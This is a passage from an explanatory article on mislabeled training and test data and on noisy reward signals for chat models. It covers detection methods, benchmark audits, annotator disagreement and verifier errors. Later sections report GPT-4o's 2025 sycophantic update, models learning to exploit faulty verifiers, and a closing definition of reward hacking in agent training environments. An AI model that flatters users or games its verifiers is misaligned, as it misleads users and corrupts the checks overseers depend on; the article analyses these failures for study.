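A high loss helps identify a wrong label only until the model memorizes that label. In one classifier that Li and colleagues trained on crowd workers' labels, a randomly chosen wrong label had a higher loss than a randomly chosen correct one 98% of the time after two passes through the data, but only 76% after 40 passes.

Some methods therefore track the loss throughout training. In *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026) record each image's loss over eight passes and summarize it in six numbers, such as its average and the size and timing of its largest drop. A clustering program then splits the images into a group whose loss falls early, as it does for most correct labels, and a group whose loss stays high or fluctuates. Doctors review the images in the second group.

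SimiFeat looks for wrong labels without training a model on them. It uses an existing model to represent each image as numbers, finds the image's ten nearest neighbors, and flags the image if its label fits poorly with theirs. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2026) tested it with between 1% and 40% of labels wrong. It flagged far too many correct labels when errors were rare. It also got worse when many labels had been changed to the same wrong class, because neighboring images that share a wrong label appear to be labeled correctly.

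### Checking a model that has memorized its labels

A team that takes over an old model may have the model and its training data but no record of the losses during training. Li and colleagues designed their method for this case. For each example, they compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss. Once a model has memorized a label, the gradient is close to zero for every parameter, but the relative sizes of these values still depend on both the image and the label.

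If a picture of a cat has the label "dog", its pattern doesn't closely match the average pattern of either class. The method finds the other class that the pattern most resembles, here probably "cat", swaps the label and recomputes the pattern. If the new pattern matches the cat average better than the old one matched the dog average, the method flags the label and proposes "cat".

On the crowd-labeled images, this method found 72% of the wrong labels with one memorized model and 61% with another, and 97–98% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The next table shows how often this method and confident learning each ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random correct one.

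| Wrong labels | Confident learning | Label swap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, 20% wrong at random | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| 10 classes, 39% wrong, from crowd workers | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 classes, 20% wrong, each moved to one similar class | 91.9% | 99.2% |
| 100 classes, 41% wrong, from crowd workers | 92.5% | 91.2% |
| 100 classes, 40% wrong, each moved to one similar class | 69.1% | 93.5% |

Confident learning and the label-swap method are about equally good at finding random errors and crowd workers' errors. When all the mislabeled examples of a class have the label of the same similar class, confident learning gets much worse and the label-swap method declines less. But the label-swap method compares each example with class averages that include the mislabeled examples, so it would probably also fail if a whole group of similar examples had the same wrong label.

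The label-swap method is weaker on text. Across nine tests with three language models, it ranked the wrong label as more suspicious only 72% of the time. A related method that also used versions of the model saved during training did so 76% of the time.

The share of labels that a detector flags is not the share that is wrong. Li and colleagues give the relationship:

share flagged = true error rate × recall / precision

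In the crowd-labeled example, 39.4% of the labels were wrong. The method had 72% recall and 97% precision, so it flagged about 29% of all labels. Treating that share as the error rate would underestimate the true rate by about ten percentage points.

### What correction gains

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 10,788 photographs of retinas. Doctors had labeled each photograph by whether it showed enough diabetic damage to need referral. The researchers deliberately reversed 648 of the labels, or 6%. The method flagged 980 images, including 488 of the 648 with reversed labels. Checking 980 random images would have found about 59 of them. Correcting the flagged labels left 1.5% of all labels wrong.

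| Training labels | Accuracy on the test set | Correct out of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% wrong | 95.93% | 1,343 |
| After repair, 1.5% wrong | 96.50% | 1,351 |
| All correct | 96.57% | 1,352 |

The repair recovered almost all of the lost accuracy, but the gain amounts to eight images. Each score is also the best of 30 passes, measured on the test images, so a difference of eight could easily be chance. There was little to gain because 6% random errors lowered accuracy only about as much as losing a quarter of the examples. The method also missed images with small lesions or poor picture quality, which are the ones doctors are most likely to mislabel in practice.

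Repair can improve accuracy much more when more labels are wrong. The 11.6-point gain mentioned earlier, which Li and colleagues got by removing flagged labels, came from datasets in which 5–60% of labels were wrong. They also compared three ways of choosing what to remove from 11 of these datasets. Average accuracy was 90.2% with the label-swap method, 90.3% with confident learning and 85.8% when they removed the examples with the highest losses. Confident learning took about 23 minutes of computing to train its four extra models, while the label-swap method checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds. A team that can spare the 23 minutes can use confident learning, the better-known method, without losing accuracy.

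Flagged labels still need a human check, because a model's predictions also differ from correct labels on hard examples. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework*, Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read lines of handwriting and stopped before it could memorize them. They ranked the lines by character error rate, roughly the share of characters where the model's output differs from the given transcription. Reviewers then checked the highest-ranked lines, and the table shows how many of the top 50 in each set contained a real error.

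| Dataset | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muharaf (historical Arabic) | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| PHTI (Pashto) | 88% | 86% | 80% |
| Ajami (Hausa and Fulfulde) | 71% | 70% | 68% |

In Muharaf's training set, 998 of the 1,431 faulty lines were in the wrong script, and others showed stamps or signatures, so many of these errors were not typing mistakes.

Flags further down the list are less likely to be right. On the Ajami test set, reviewing every line with a character error rate above 50% would find 52% of the known errors, and 87% of the reviewed lines would be faulty. Lowering the cutoff to 25% would find 66% of the errors, but only 58% of the reviewed lines would be faulty.

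Al-azzawi and colleagues then removed the faulty lines, first from the test set and then from the training set as well. The next table shows the model's character error rate on the test set, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Original data | Clean test set | Clean test and training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muharaf | 10.11% | 8.47% | 8.26% |
| PHTI | 8.22% | 7.42% | 7.33% |
| Ajami | 10.59% | 9.42% | 8.78% |

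Most of the improvement came from cleaning the test set, which changes the measurement but not the model. Training on clean data clearly helped only on Ajami, where 8.5% of the training lines were faulty and many were cut off or upside down.

### A review of 400,000 labels

Testing a detector properly requires real errors and a person who has checked every label, including those the detector didn't flag. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) provides such a test. RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. Its 400,000 pages became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Seven undergraduate volunteers checked the label on every page over about two years, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or doubted.

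They found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong: 5.2% of the pages didn't fit any of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different category, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. In some categories, most of the relabeled pages belonged to the same other category. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the reviewers moved to another category, 84% were memos, and 87% of the relabeled "invoices" were budgets.

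RVL-CDIP has no official category definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. For example, pictures of checks appeared under both "budget" and "invoice". They assigned checks to "budget", where they were more common, so every check labeled "invoice" counted as an error. Another team would separate some categories differently, particularly letters and memos, so the 10.5% depends partly on the definitions Larson and Leach chose.

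An earlier sample of 16,000 training pages had given an estimated error rate of 9.8%, compared with 10.45% for the full review of the training set. A team that only wants its error rate can therefore review a sample and save most of the two years.

Larson and Leach ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using predictions from eleven models. Counting the labels that reviewers were unsure about, 11.8% of these pages had a bad label, but confident learning estimated between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on the model. Of the pages it flagged, 40–57% had a bad label, but it found only 10.5–22.8% of the bad labels. The next table shows averages over all the models for six categories.

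| Category | Bad labels | Pages flagged | Bad labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 12.3% |
| Budget | 21.3% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| Form | 16.5% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 40.2% |
| Résumé | 1.5% | 1.6% | 32.0% |

Letters had by far the most bad labels, but a team that used the flags to decide where to look would have started with forms and presentations. The simple rule of flagging every disagreement between model and label found more of the bad labels (24–38%) with only slightly lower precision.

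### Why confident learning missed most of the errors

Confident learning flags a label when a model trained on other labels predicts a different one. If a faulty prompt labels every elevation question HEIGHT, a model trained on three quarters of those questions will confidently predict HEIGHT for the rest. Those predictions match the faulty labels, so the method flags none of them. A better model doesn't help, because it learns the faulty rule more reliably. Of the eleven models Larson and Leach tried, the most accurate, LayoutLMv3, found the fewest bad labels.

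The method can miss errors even when most similar examples have correct labels. Suppose 40% of memos of a certain kind are labeled "letter". A well-trained model will give each memo of this kind about a 60% probability of being a memo and 40% of being a letter. If the threshold for both classes is around 90%, the method leaves all of these memos out of the table and doesn't count any of them as mislabeled.

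In RVL-CDIP, the models could also reproduce wrong labels by using the identification codes that the parties stamped on the documents during the lawsuits. Pages with similar codes often have the same label, and a classifier that saw only the codes matched the label 69% of the time. When the researchers erased the codes from the test pages, image models' accuracy fell by 12–18 points on pages whose labels the reviewers had doubted or rejected without a replacement, but by only 2–4 points on the remaining pages. The models had used the codes mostly to guess labels that the content of the page didn't support.

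Teams should therefore check a random sample of labels as well as the flagged ones. Checking flagged labels finds isolated mistakes efficiently, but teams need the random sample to estimate how many errors the detector misses.

### Retraining on the repaired labels

Larson and Leach relabeled the pages that belonged in another category, removed the other bad pages, and retrained 13 models. The table shows the accuracy of five of them in percent. The new documents are 1,002 pages from other sources.

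| Model | Original test labels | Repaired test labels | Repaired test labels, retrained | New documents | New documents, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88.9 | 91.2 | 93.4 | 84.6 | 85.7 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3 | 93.1 | 95.7 | 86.6 | 91.7 |
| DiT (image) | 92.8 | 93.1 | 95.9 | 71.2 | 86.9 |
| Word counts and image features | 93.1 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 89.8 | 97.3 |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | 94.8 | 94.6 | 97.5 | 83.7 | 97.2 |

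Retraining added 2.2 to 2.8 points on the repaired test set. Most of this gain could come from the 1,166 relabeled test pages alone. LayoutLMv3 originally gave the corrected label to only 16% of them and the old label to 76%, so a model that has learned the new definitions will do better on those pages.

The gains on new documents are better evidence that the models improved, and for several models they are much larger, but they still call for some caution. Almost all of LayoutLMv3's gain came from handwritten pages, where the retrained models were right 93% of the time and the original ones 16–31%. The researchers also collected the new documents using their own understanding of the categories, which favors models trained on labels that follow that understanding.

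### Wrong labels in test sets

Suppose 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no test set are wrong at random. A model that is 97% accurate matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 ≈ 92.3%

A second model that is only 95% accurate, but whose mistakes exactly match the wrong labels, scores 100%, almost eight points higher than the more accurate first model.

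A model can't learn an annotator's random slips, but it can come close to the second case if the same faulty source labeled both the training and test sets, as with the elevation questions earlier.

Correcting the test labels in RVL-CDIP had a similar effect. LayoutLMv3 beat a simple classifier based on word counts and image features by 1.7 points on the original labels, but the simple classifier led by 0.2 points on the corrected ones, before any retraining. LayoutLMv3's original lead came partly from reproducing the label errors more often.

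The model LayoutLLM has the best published score on the original labels, 98.8%, so it missed about 480 of the 40,000 test pages. Reviewers found errors in the labels of 4,317 pages. Even if all of LayoutLLM's misses were on those pages, it must have given the original label for at least 89% of them.

Interest in test labels grew after Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller's 2021 study of ten popular test sets, the source of the 3.3% average in the first section. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, which contains sketches. They also found that correcting the labels can change which model ranks first. They used confident learning to choose which labels to check, and people confirmed only about half of those it flagged. The RVL-CDIP results suggest that this approach could have missed many systematic errors, so 3.3% is best read as a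 minimum.

### Reference queries for databases

Test sets that take expertise to label can have much higher error rates. In a text-to-SQL benchmark, a system has to answer a question by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The label is a reference query, and the system's answer counts as correct if both queries return the same result. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random examples from BIRD, a leading text-to-SQL benchmark, and found errors in 68 (34%). Some had faulty queries, and others had ambiguous questions or inconsistent data.

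BIRD's own team had already tried to fix the problem. The version it released in November 2025, reviewed by five doctoral students and engineers from industry, still contained 47 of the 68 errors.

SALUS, the researchers' automatic checker, uses the weak supervision methods from earlier sections to look for errors in the benchmark. Several language models each write a query for the same question, and labeling functions then vote on whether the reference query is correct. Some functions compare the queries' results, some compare their structure, and some check the wording, for example whether a "how many" question has a query that counts. A label model combines the votes. The system then trains on the combined labels with the highest confidence to learn which language model to trust for each kind of query.

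On 298 human-checked examples, SALUS had an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for a majority vote of four language models, so most of its accuracy comes from asking several models, and the more elaborate steps add a little. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if four models are each right 65% of the time and err independently, the chance that all four are wrong is at most 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. But language models often make the same mistakes and may all read an ambiguous question the same way, so the real risk is probably higher.

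SALUS estimates that 37% of the examples in BIRD's development set and 27% of those in Spider, an older benchmark, have errors. The BIRD estimate falls within the hand check's 95% interval of about 28–41%. Other audits of these benchmarks report error rates from 7% to more than 50%, partly because they define errors differently.

The best systems on BIRD are only one to three points apart. Zhou and colleagues calculate that, with errors this common, a gap of less than about five points can't reliably show which of two systems is better, and the top system can't be distinguished from the next 20. When another audit they cite corrected the reference queries, systems' rankings changed by up to nine places. The next section covers the further damage that wrong reference answers can do when developers use them to train language models.

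### Objects that nobody labeled

An object detection model draws a box around each object in an image and names it, so annotators can miss objects as well as mislabel them. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people relabel four popular benchmarks. Annotators marked every object they could see, others drew the boxes, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained. The number of labeled objects rose by 60% in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, by 40% in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and by 5% and 9% in the other two.

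In COCO, the researchers counted 16,219 missing boxes, 7,736 badly placed ones and only 254 with the wrong class. Many of the missing objects were small or partly hidden. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels high, with at least 80% agreement on the class, reduces the number of missing boxes to 2,685. KITTI's number falls from 22,710 to 961. Its creators had also deliberately left some areas of the images unlabeled. The 60% increase therefore doesn't mean the original annotators were careless.

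In a sample of COCO images, experts found that the original labels missed 13.1% of objects and the new labels still missed 6.1%.

Programs that look for wrong labels had done well on errors that researchers planted, but Penquitt and colleagues found that they struggled with these real ones. A method that only examines existing boxes, like the one Sieberichs and colleagues tested, cannot find an object that has no box.

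The models' scores changed with the new labels, but their ranking stayed largely the same. This is a little surprising, because the old benchmarks count a correct detection of an unlabeled car as a false alarm, which should lower the scores of the most thorough models most. These benchmarks may still be good enough for choosing between two detectors, but not for estimating how many pedestrians the chosen one will miss.

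## Conflicting training signals in deployed language models

Developers also train chat models such as ChatGPT on sources that are incomplete and contradict each other. Most of these sources provide a score for a whole response, rather than a correct answer as a label does. The model learns to write responses that get higher scores.

### How a chat model learns after pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency but doesn't make it a good assistant. Developers then train it on example answers, which are ordinary labels. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the answers as ideal responses from people or existing models.

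Many requests have no single ideal response, so developers also collect preferences. An annotator reads two responses to the same request and chooses the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

In the Bradley–Terry model, if 70% of annotators prefer A to B, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. A label model also assigns a weight of 0.85 to a source that is right 70% of the time.

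The last stage is reinforcement learning. The chat model writes responses, developers' software rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The rating usually combines several reward signals. OpenAI's signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. Signals can come from reward models, users, or verifiers, which are programs or models that decide whether an output is correct.

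Developers also choose how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a user writes that the Eiffel Tower is 500 meters tall and asks for a sign that says so. One response corrects the height, and another agrees and writes the sign. The scores below are invented.

| | Corrects the user | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| User feedback | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with weights of 80% and 20% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
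| Total with weights of 50% and 50% | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The model learns to correct such users with the first set of weights and to agree with them with the second, although neither signal has changed.

A label model also combines imperfect sources, but it estimates their weights from their votes, while developers of chat models set the weights by judgment and experiment. Labeling functions vote on a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning a chat model generates its own responses and produces more of whatever scored well. An error that affects almost none of its early responses can therefore affect most of its later ones.

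### How often annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual annotations behind two preference datasets whose creators originally released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. They preferred different responses on 39% of pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. In HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators scored each response, the figure was 24%.

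Carelessness explains only a small part of the disagreement between annotators. When the researchers sorted samples of the disagreements by cause, response length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a question about a gold or silver necklace should get an answer of 356 words or 53. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. These percentages are rough, because the researchers agreed with each other about the causes only moderately, scoring 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance level.

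Experts don't agree with each other much more than other annotators do. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analyzes MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of pairs. Even on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, the experts' answer differed from the crowd's on 23.6%, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha calls 9.2% a floor because these pairs are easier, but it is better treated as a rough estimate, since the figure for the full dataset ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on how one breaks ties.

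People also contradict their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. There were only 75 comparisons, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. The researchers found "slightly better" judgments so inconsistent that they tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better".

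Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotations record no preference, because people without an opinion still answer when asked. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also flip some majorities, so inconsistency may not explain the whole figure. Checking consistency also misses disagreement about what a label means. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can still be consistent.

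Automatic estimates of how many preference labels are wrong vary so much that they are hard to use. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies confident learning, the method from the previous section, to five public datasets.

| Dataset | Annotators | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
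| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

If 47.8% of yes-or-no labels were really wrong at random, only about 4% of the signal would remain. The detector's model probably couldn't predict many of the choices in SHP, and the method counted these as suspicious. The low figures aren't reassuring either, since confident learning missed most of the bad labels in Larson and Leach's scanned documents.

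### What the disagreement does to reward models

Random labeling errors shrink the gap between a reward model's scores for better and worse responses well before they noticeably lower its accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that randomly swapping the preferred and rejected responses in 10% of HH-RLHF pairs lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score gap fell by half when 16.3% of pairs were swapped for one model and 32.6% for another.

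Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if 95% of people prefer response A to response B, A's score should be ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 higher than B's. If 16.3% of the labels flip, the observed share preferring A falls to about 80% and the gap shrinks to about 1.41. The reward model still ranks A first, so its accuracy on this pair doesn't change, but the extra reward for writing A instead of B falls by more than half. When several signals are combined in a weighted total, a signal whose gaps shrink also has less influence relative to the others, unless the developers rescale it.

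Larger amounts of random error also lower accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy on a reward-model benchmark from 84.3% to 75.7%. Some of the arbitrary labels will have been right by luck. Replacing all the labels lowered accuracy to 53.2%, close to chance.

Contradictory preferences can also teach a reward model to rely on superficial cues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn cues such as text format. A likely explanation is that the opposing judgments about content cancel out, while some smaller tendency that most annotators share remains. Even the reward model that *Aligning to Illusions* describes as trained on pure noise ranked responses by length instead of scoring them randomly.

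Standard reward models also obscure annotator disagreement in the scores they pass to later training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. It scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 points apart when they disagreed, and 0.86 points apart when most called the pair a tie. The model therefore rewarded one side's preference in a contested pair almost as strongly as a unanimous preference. When the researchers instead predicted a range of scores for each response, the model became better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones.

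Developers who look only at model rankings may not notice any of this. Jha ranked six chat models by the experts' preferences and by the crowd's and got the same order, because most disagreements cancel out over thousands of comparisons. With ten models spread over the same range, Jha calculates an 86% chance that at least one would change places. A reward model learns from individual pairs, so there is less reason to expect its errors to cancel out, but Jha did not test this.

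Teams that use a language model as the judge still have to choose between groups of annotators. The three judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd 3.7 to 6.9 points more often than with the experts. A bigger problem was that the judges reversed their preference on 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the two responses was swapped. Teams should therefore run every comparison in both orders.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

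In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

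The Eiffel Tower example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. With those scores, the response that corrects the user wins as long as the primary signal has more than about 56% of the weight. Lowering that weight from 80% to 70% does not change which response wins, so a team that tests this change alone will see no problem. Three such changes lower the weight to 50%, and the response that agrees with the user wins.

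Reinforcement learning can then turn a small advantage into a large change in behavior. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from the standard setup, which rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means stronger training.

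Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores one point higher than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^β. At β = 1, the model agrees 54% of the time, and at β = 2, 76%. A model that starts at 1% reaches only 7% at β = 2, so the bias has the most effect when the model was already undecided. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that rewards often favored agreement and that this changed behavior in every setup they tried.

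OpenAI ran several kinds of tests before the release, and each failed to detect the model's sycophancy for a different reason. The automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on the list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.

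That last test was weaker than it looks because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. The faulty prompt in earlier sections caused the same problem when it labeled both the training and test sets. The experts' impressions were more independent evidence, but OpenAI released the model anyway. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

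*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, OpenAI said that the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift toward flattery, and it called the whole diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI published no measurements of the separate changes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let such problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

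### Goblins

OpenAI's next well-known case is a better example of diagnosis, because investigators traced ChatGPT's strange habit of mentioning goblins to one reward signal. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI first looked into the habit after it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in a few responses asked the investigators to include it in their check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

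After GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI compared different groups of users. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options was "Nerdy". It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The rate of mentions was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as high in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Measuring one slice separately told the investigators where to look, but not why. The Nerdy personality's instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might have been enough to produce goblins without any fault in training.

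The investigators then compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out for giving higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. A signal with no such tendency should favor them in about half. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores, but the model produces a huge number of responses in training, so even a modest advantage could have a large effect.

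This still didn't explain the goblins in other users' conversations, because developers had applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with or without those instructions. The model had learned a general habit from a reward that its developers meant for one setting.

Reusing the model's own responses probably helped the habit spread:

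1. The Nerdy reward favored playful responses, and some of these mentioned goblins.
2. Training made such responses more common.
3. Developers used some of the model's responses as example answers for later training.
4. The model learned from those examples to mention goblins even more.

In step 3, the habit moves from a reward signal into ordinary labels, so removing the reward no longer removes it. OpenAI searched the example answers for GPT-5.5 and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons appeared suspiciously often, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

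OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of goblins fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. The company added an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

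The evidence for the reward signal is good because it comes from comparing responses to the same tasks. The evidence for the loop is weaker. The increase in GPT-5.5 fits it, but OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the reused responses to see whether the goblins would disappear. Either way, teams that reuse a model's output should record which model and reward produced each example so they can remove the affected ones later.

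### Verifiers that make mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace opinions with a verifier, which compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs its program against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Verifiers still make mistakes. For example, a simple one may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is written as "1/2".

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of mistakes made by verifiers. A false accept rewards a wrong answer, and a false reject gives no reward for a correct one. Verifiers that compare answers by fixed rules mostly make false rejects. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers, although there are exceptions. The table shows one study's results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

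| Verifier | False accepts | False rejects | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

The last column is a single measure of how much signal remains:

J = 1 − false accept rate − false reject rate

On average, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 minus the false reject rate, and a wrong answer receives a reward equal to the false accept rate. J is the first average minus the second. A widely used training method compares each response's reward with the average reward of the model's other attempts at the same problem, so only J affects what the model learns. If both error rates equal r, then J is 1 − 2r, the same factor by which random errors shrink the signal in ordinary labels.

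If the errors are random, theory predicts that the model still improves, but more slowly, when J is positive, learns nothing when J is zero, and gets worse when J is negative. In one of the reviewed experiments, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions (J = 0.2). Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. With 50% flipped, it didn't learn.

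This tolerance doesn't extend to every model. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4. The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. In another study, flipping all the rewards for up to 15% of questions lowered scores by less than 2 points, but flipping 10% of rewards on individual responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Errors that only slow learning can also leave a model permanently behind if training ends at a fixed time, before the model catches up.

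Results for Qwen models may also be too optimistic. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest more than half the time, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. A high score after training on bad rewards may therefore partly reflect what the model had already learned, though researchers still disagree about why the random rewards worked.

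Wrong reference answers do more lasting damage than random flips. They can also be common. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of database-query tasks in which 62% had annotation errors. In the experiment they describe, researchers replaced correct reference answers in mathematics with the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. A correction for random errors failed even when given the true error rates. The only remedy that worked was rechecking the references.

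### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The worst errors are false accepts that depend on some feature of the response, because a model can learn to produce that feature. Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong answer with a certain feature, makes no other mistakes, and only 1% of the model's wrong answers have the feature at first. An engineer who tests the verifier then will find a false accept rate of 1% and a J of 0.99. But those answers earn the full reward, so training makes the feature more common. Once 90% of wrong answers have it, the same verifier has a J of 0.10.

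Researchers tested this by planting such errors in a verifier for simple reasoning problems. One planted error lowered the share of problems the model solved from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another stopped its progress at 64.3%. A third, which earned a reward only half the time, had no such effect. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded feature, multiplied by how much extra reward the feature earned. A weak model may therefore be safe with a faulty verifier that a stronger model would exploit.

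The same thing happens with errors that nobody introduced on purpose. In one study that used a language model as the verifier, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems. The runs differed only in their random starting point, so a team that trains once and sees no collapse has learned little about the verifier.

A model can't exploit every systematic error. When some programming tests let wrong programs pass, the training reward rose by 8.37 points more than it should have, but accuracy on new problems barely changed. A verifier that rejects correct answers mostly slows learning and can lower the final score, though the model may also learn odd habits that happen to satisfy the verifier.

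Improving a verifier's accuracy before training helps less than one might expect. One verifier was far better than a standard rule-based one at telling right answers from wrong, but raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. Engineers also need to measure the verifier's errors during training, on the responses the model is currently writing, and compare its rewards with those of a more reliable check. In the experiment with planted errors, when a perfect verifier was used at every tenth step, errors that had caused a permanent plateau only delayed learning. Preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier at every second step, which would be expensive with human experts.

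Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems. None studied how verifier errors affect training on the long tasks that AI agents now carry out, such as fixing a large program.

### Training environments that rewarded cheating

Developers train agents in environments that each combine a task, a simulated computer to work on and a verifier that checks the result. Any of these can be defective. If the verifier is weak, a model can earn the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. If the task is impossible, cheating may be the only way to earn the reward.

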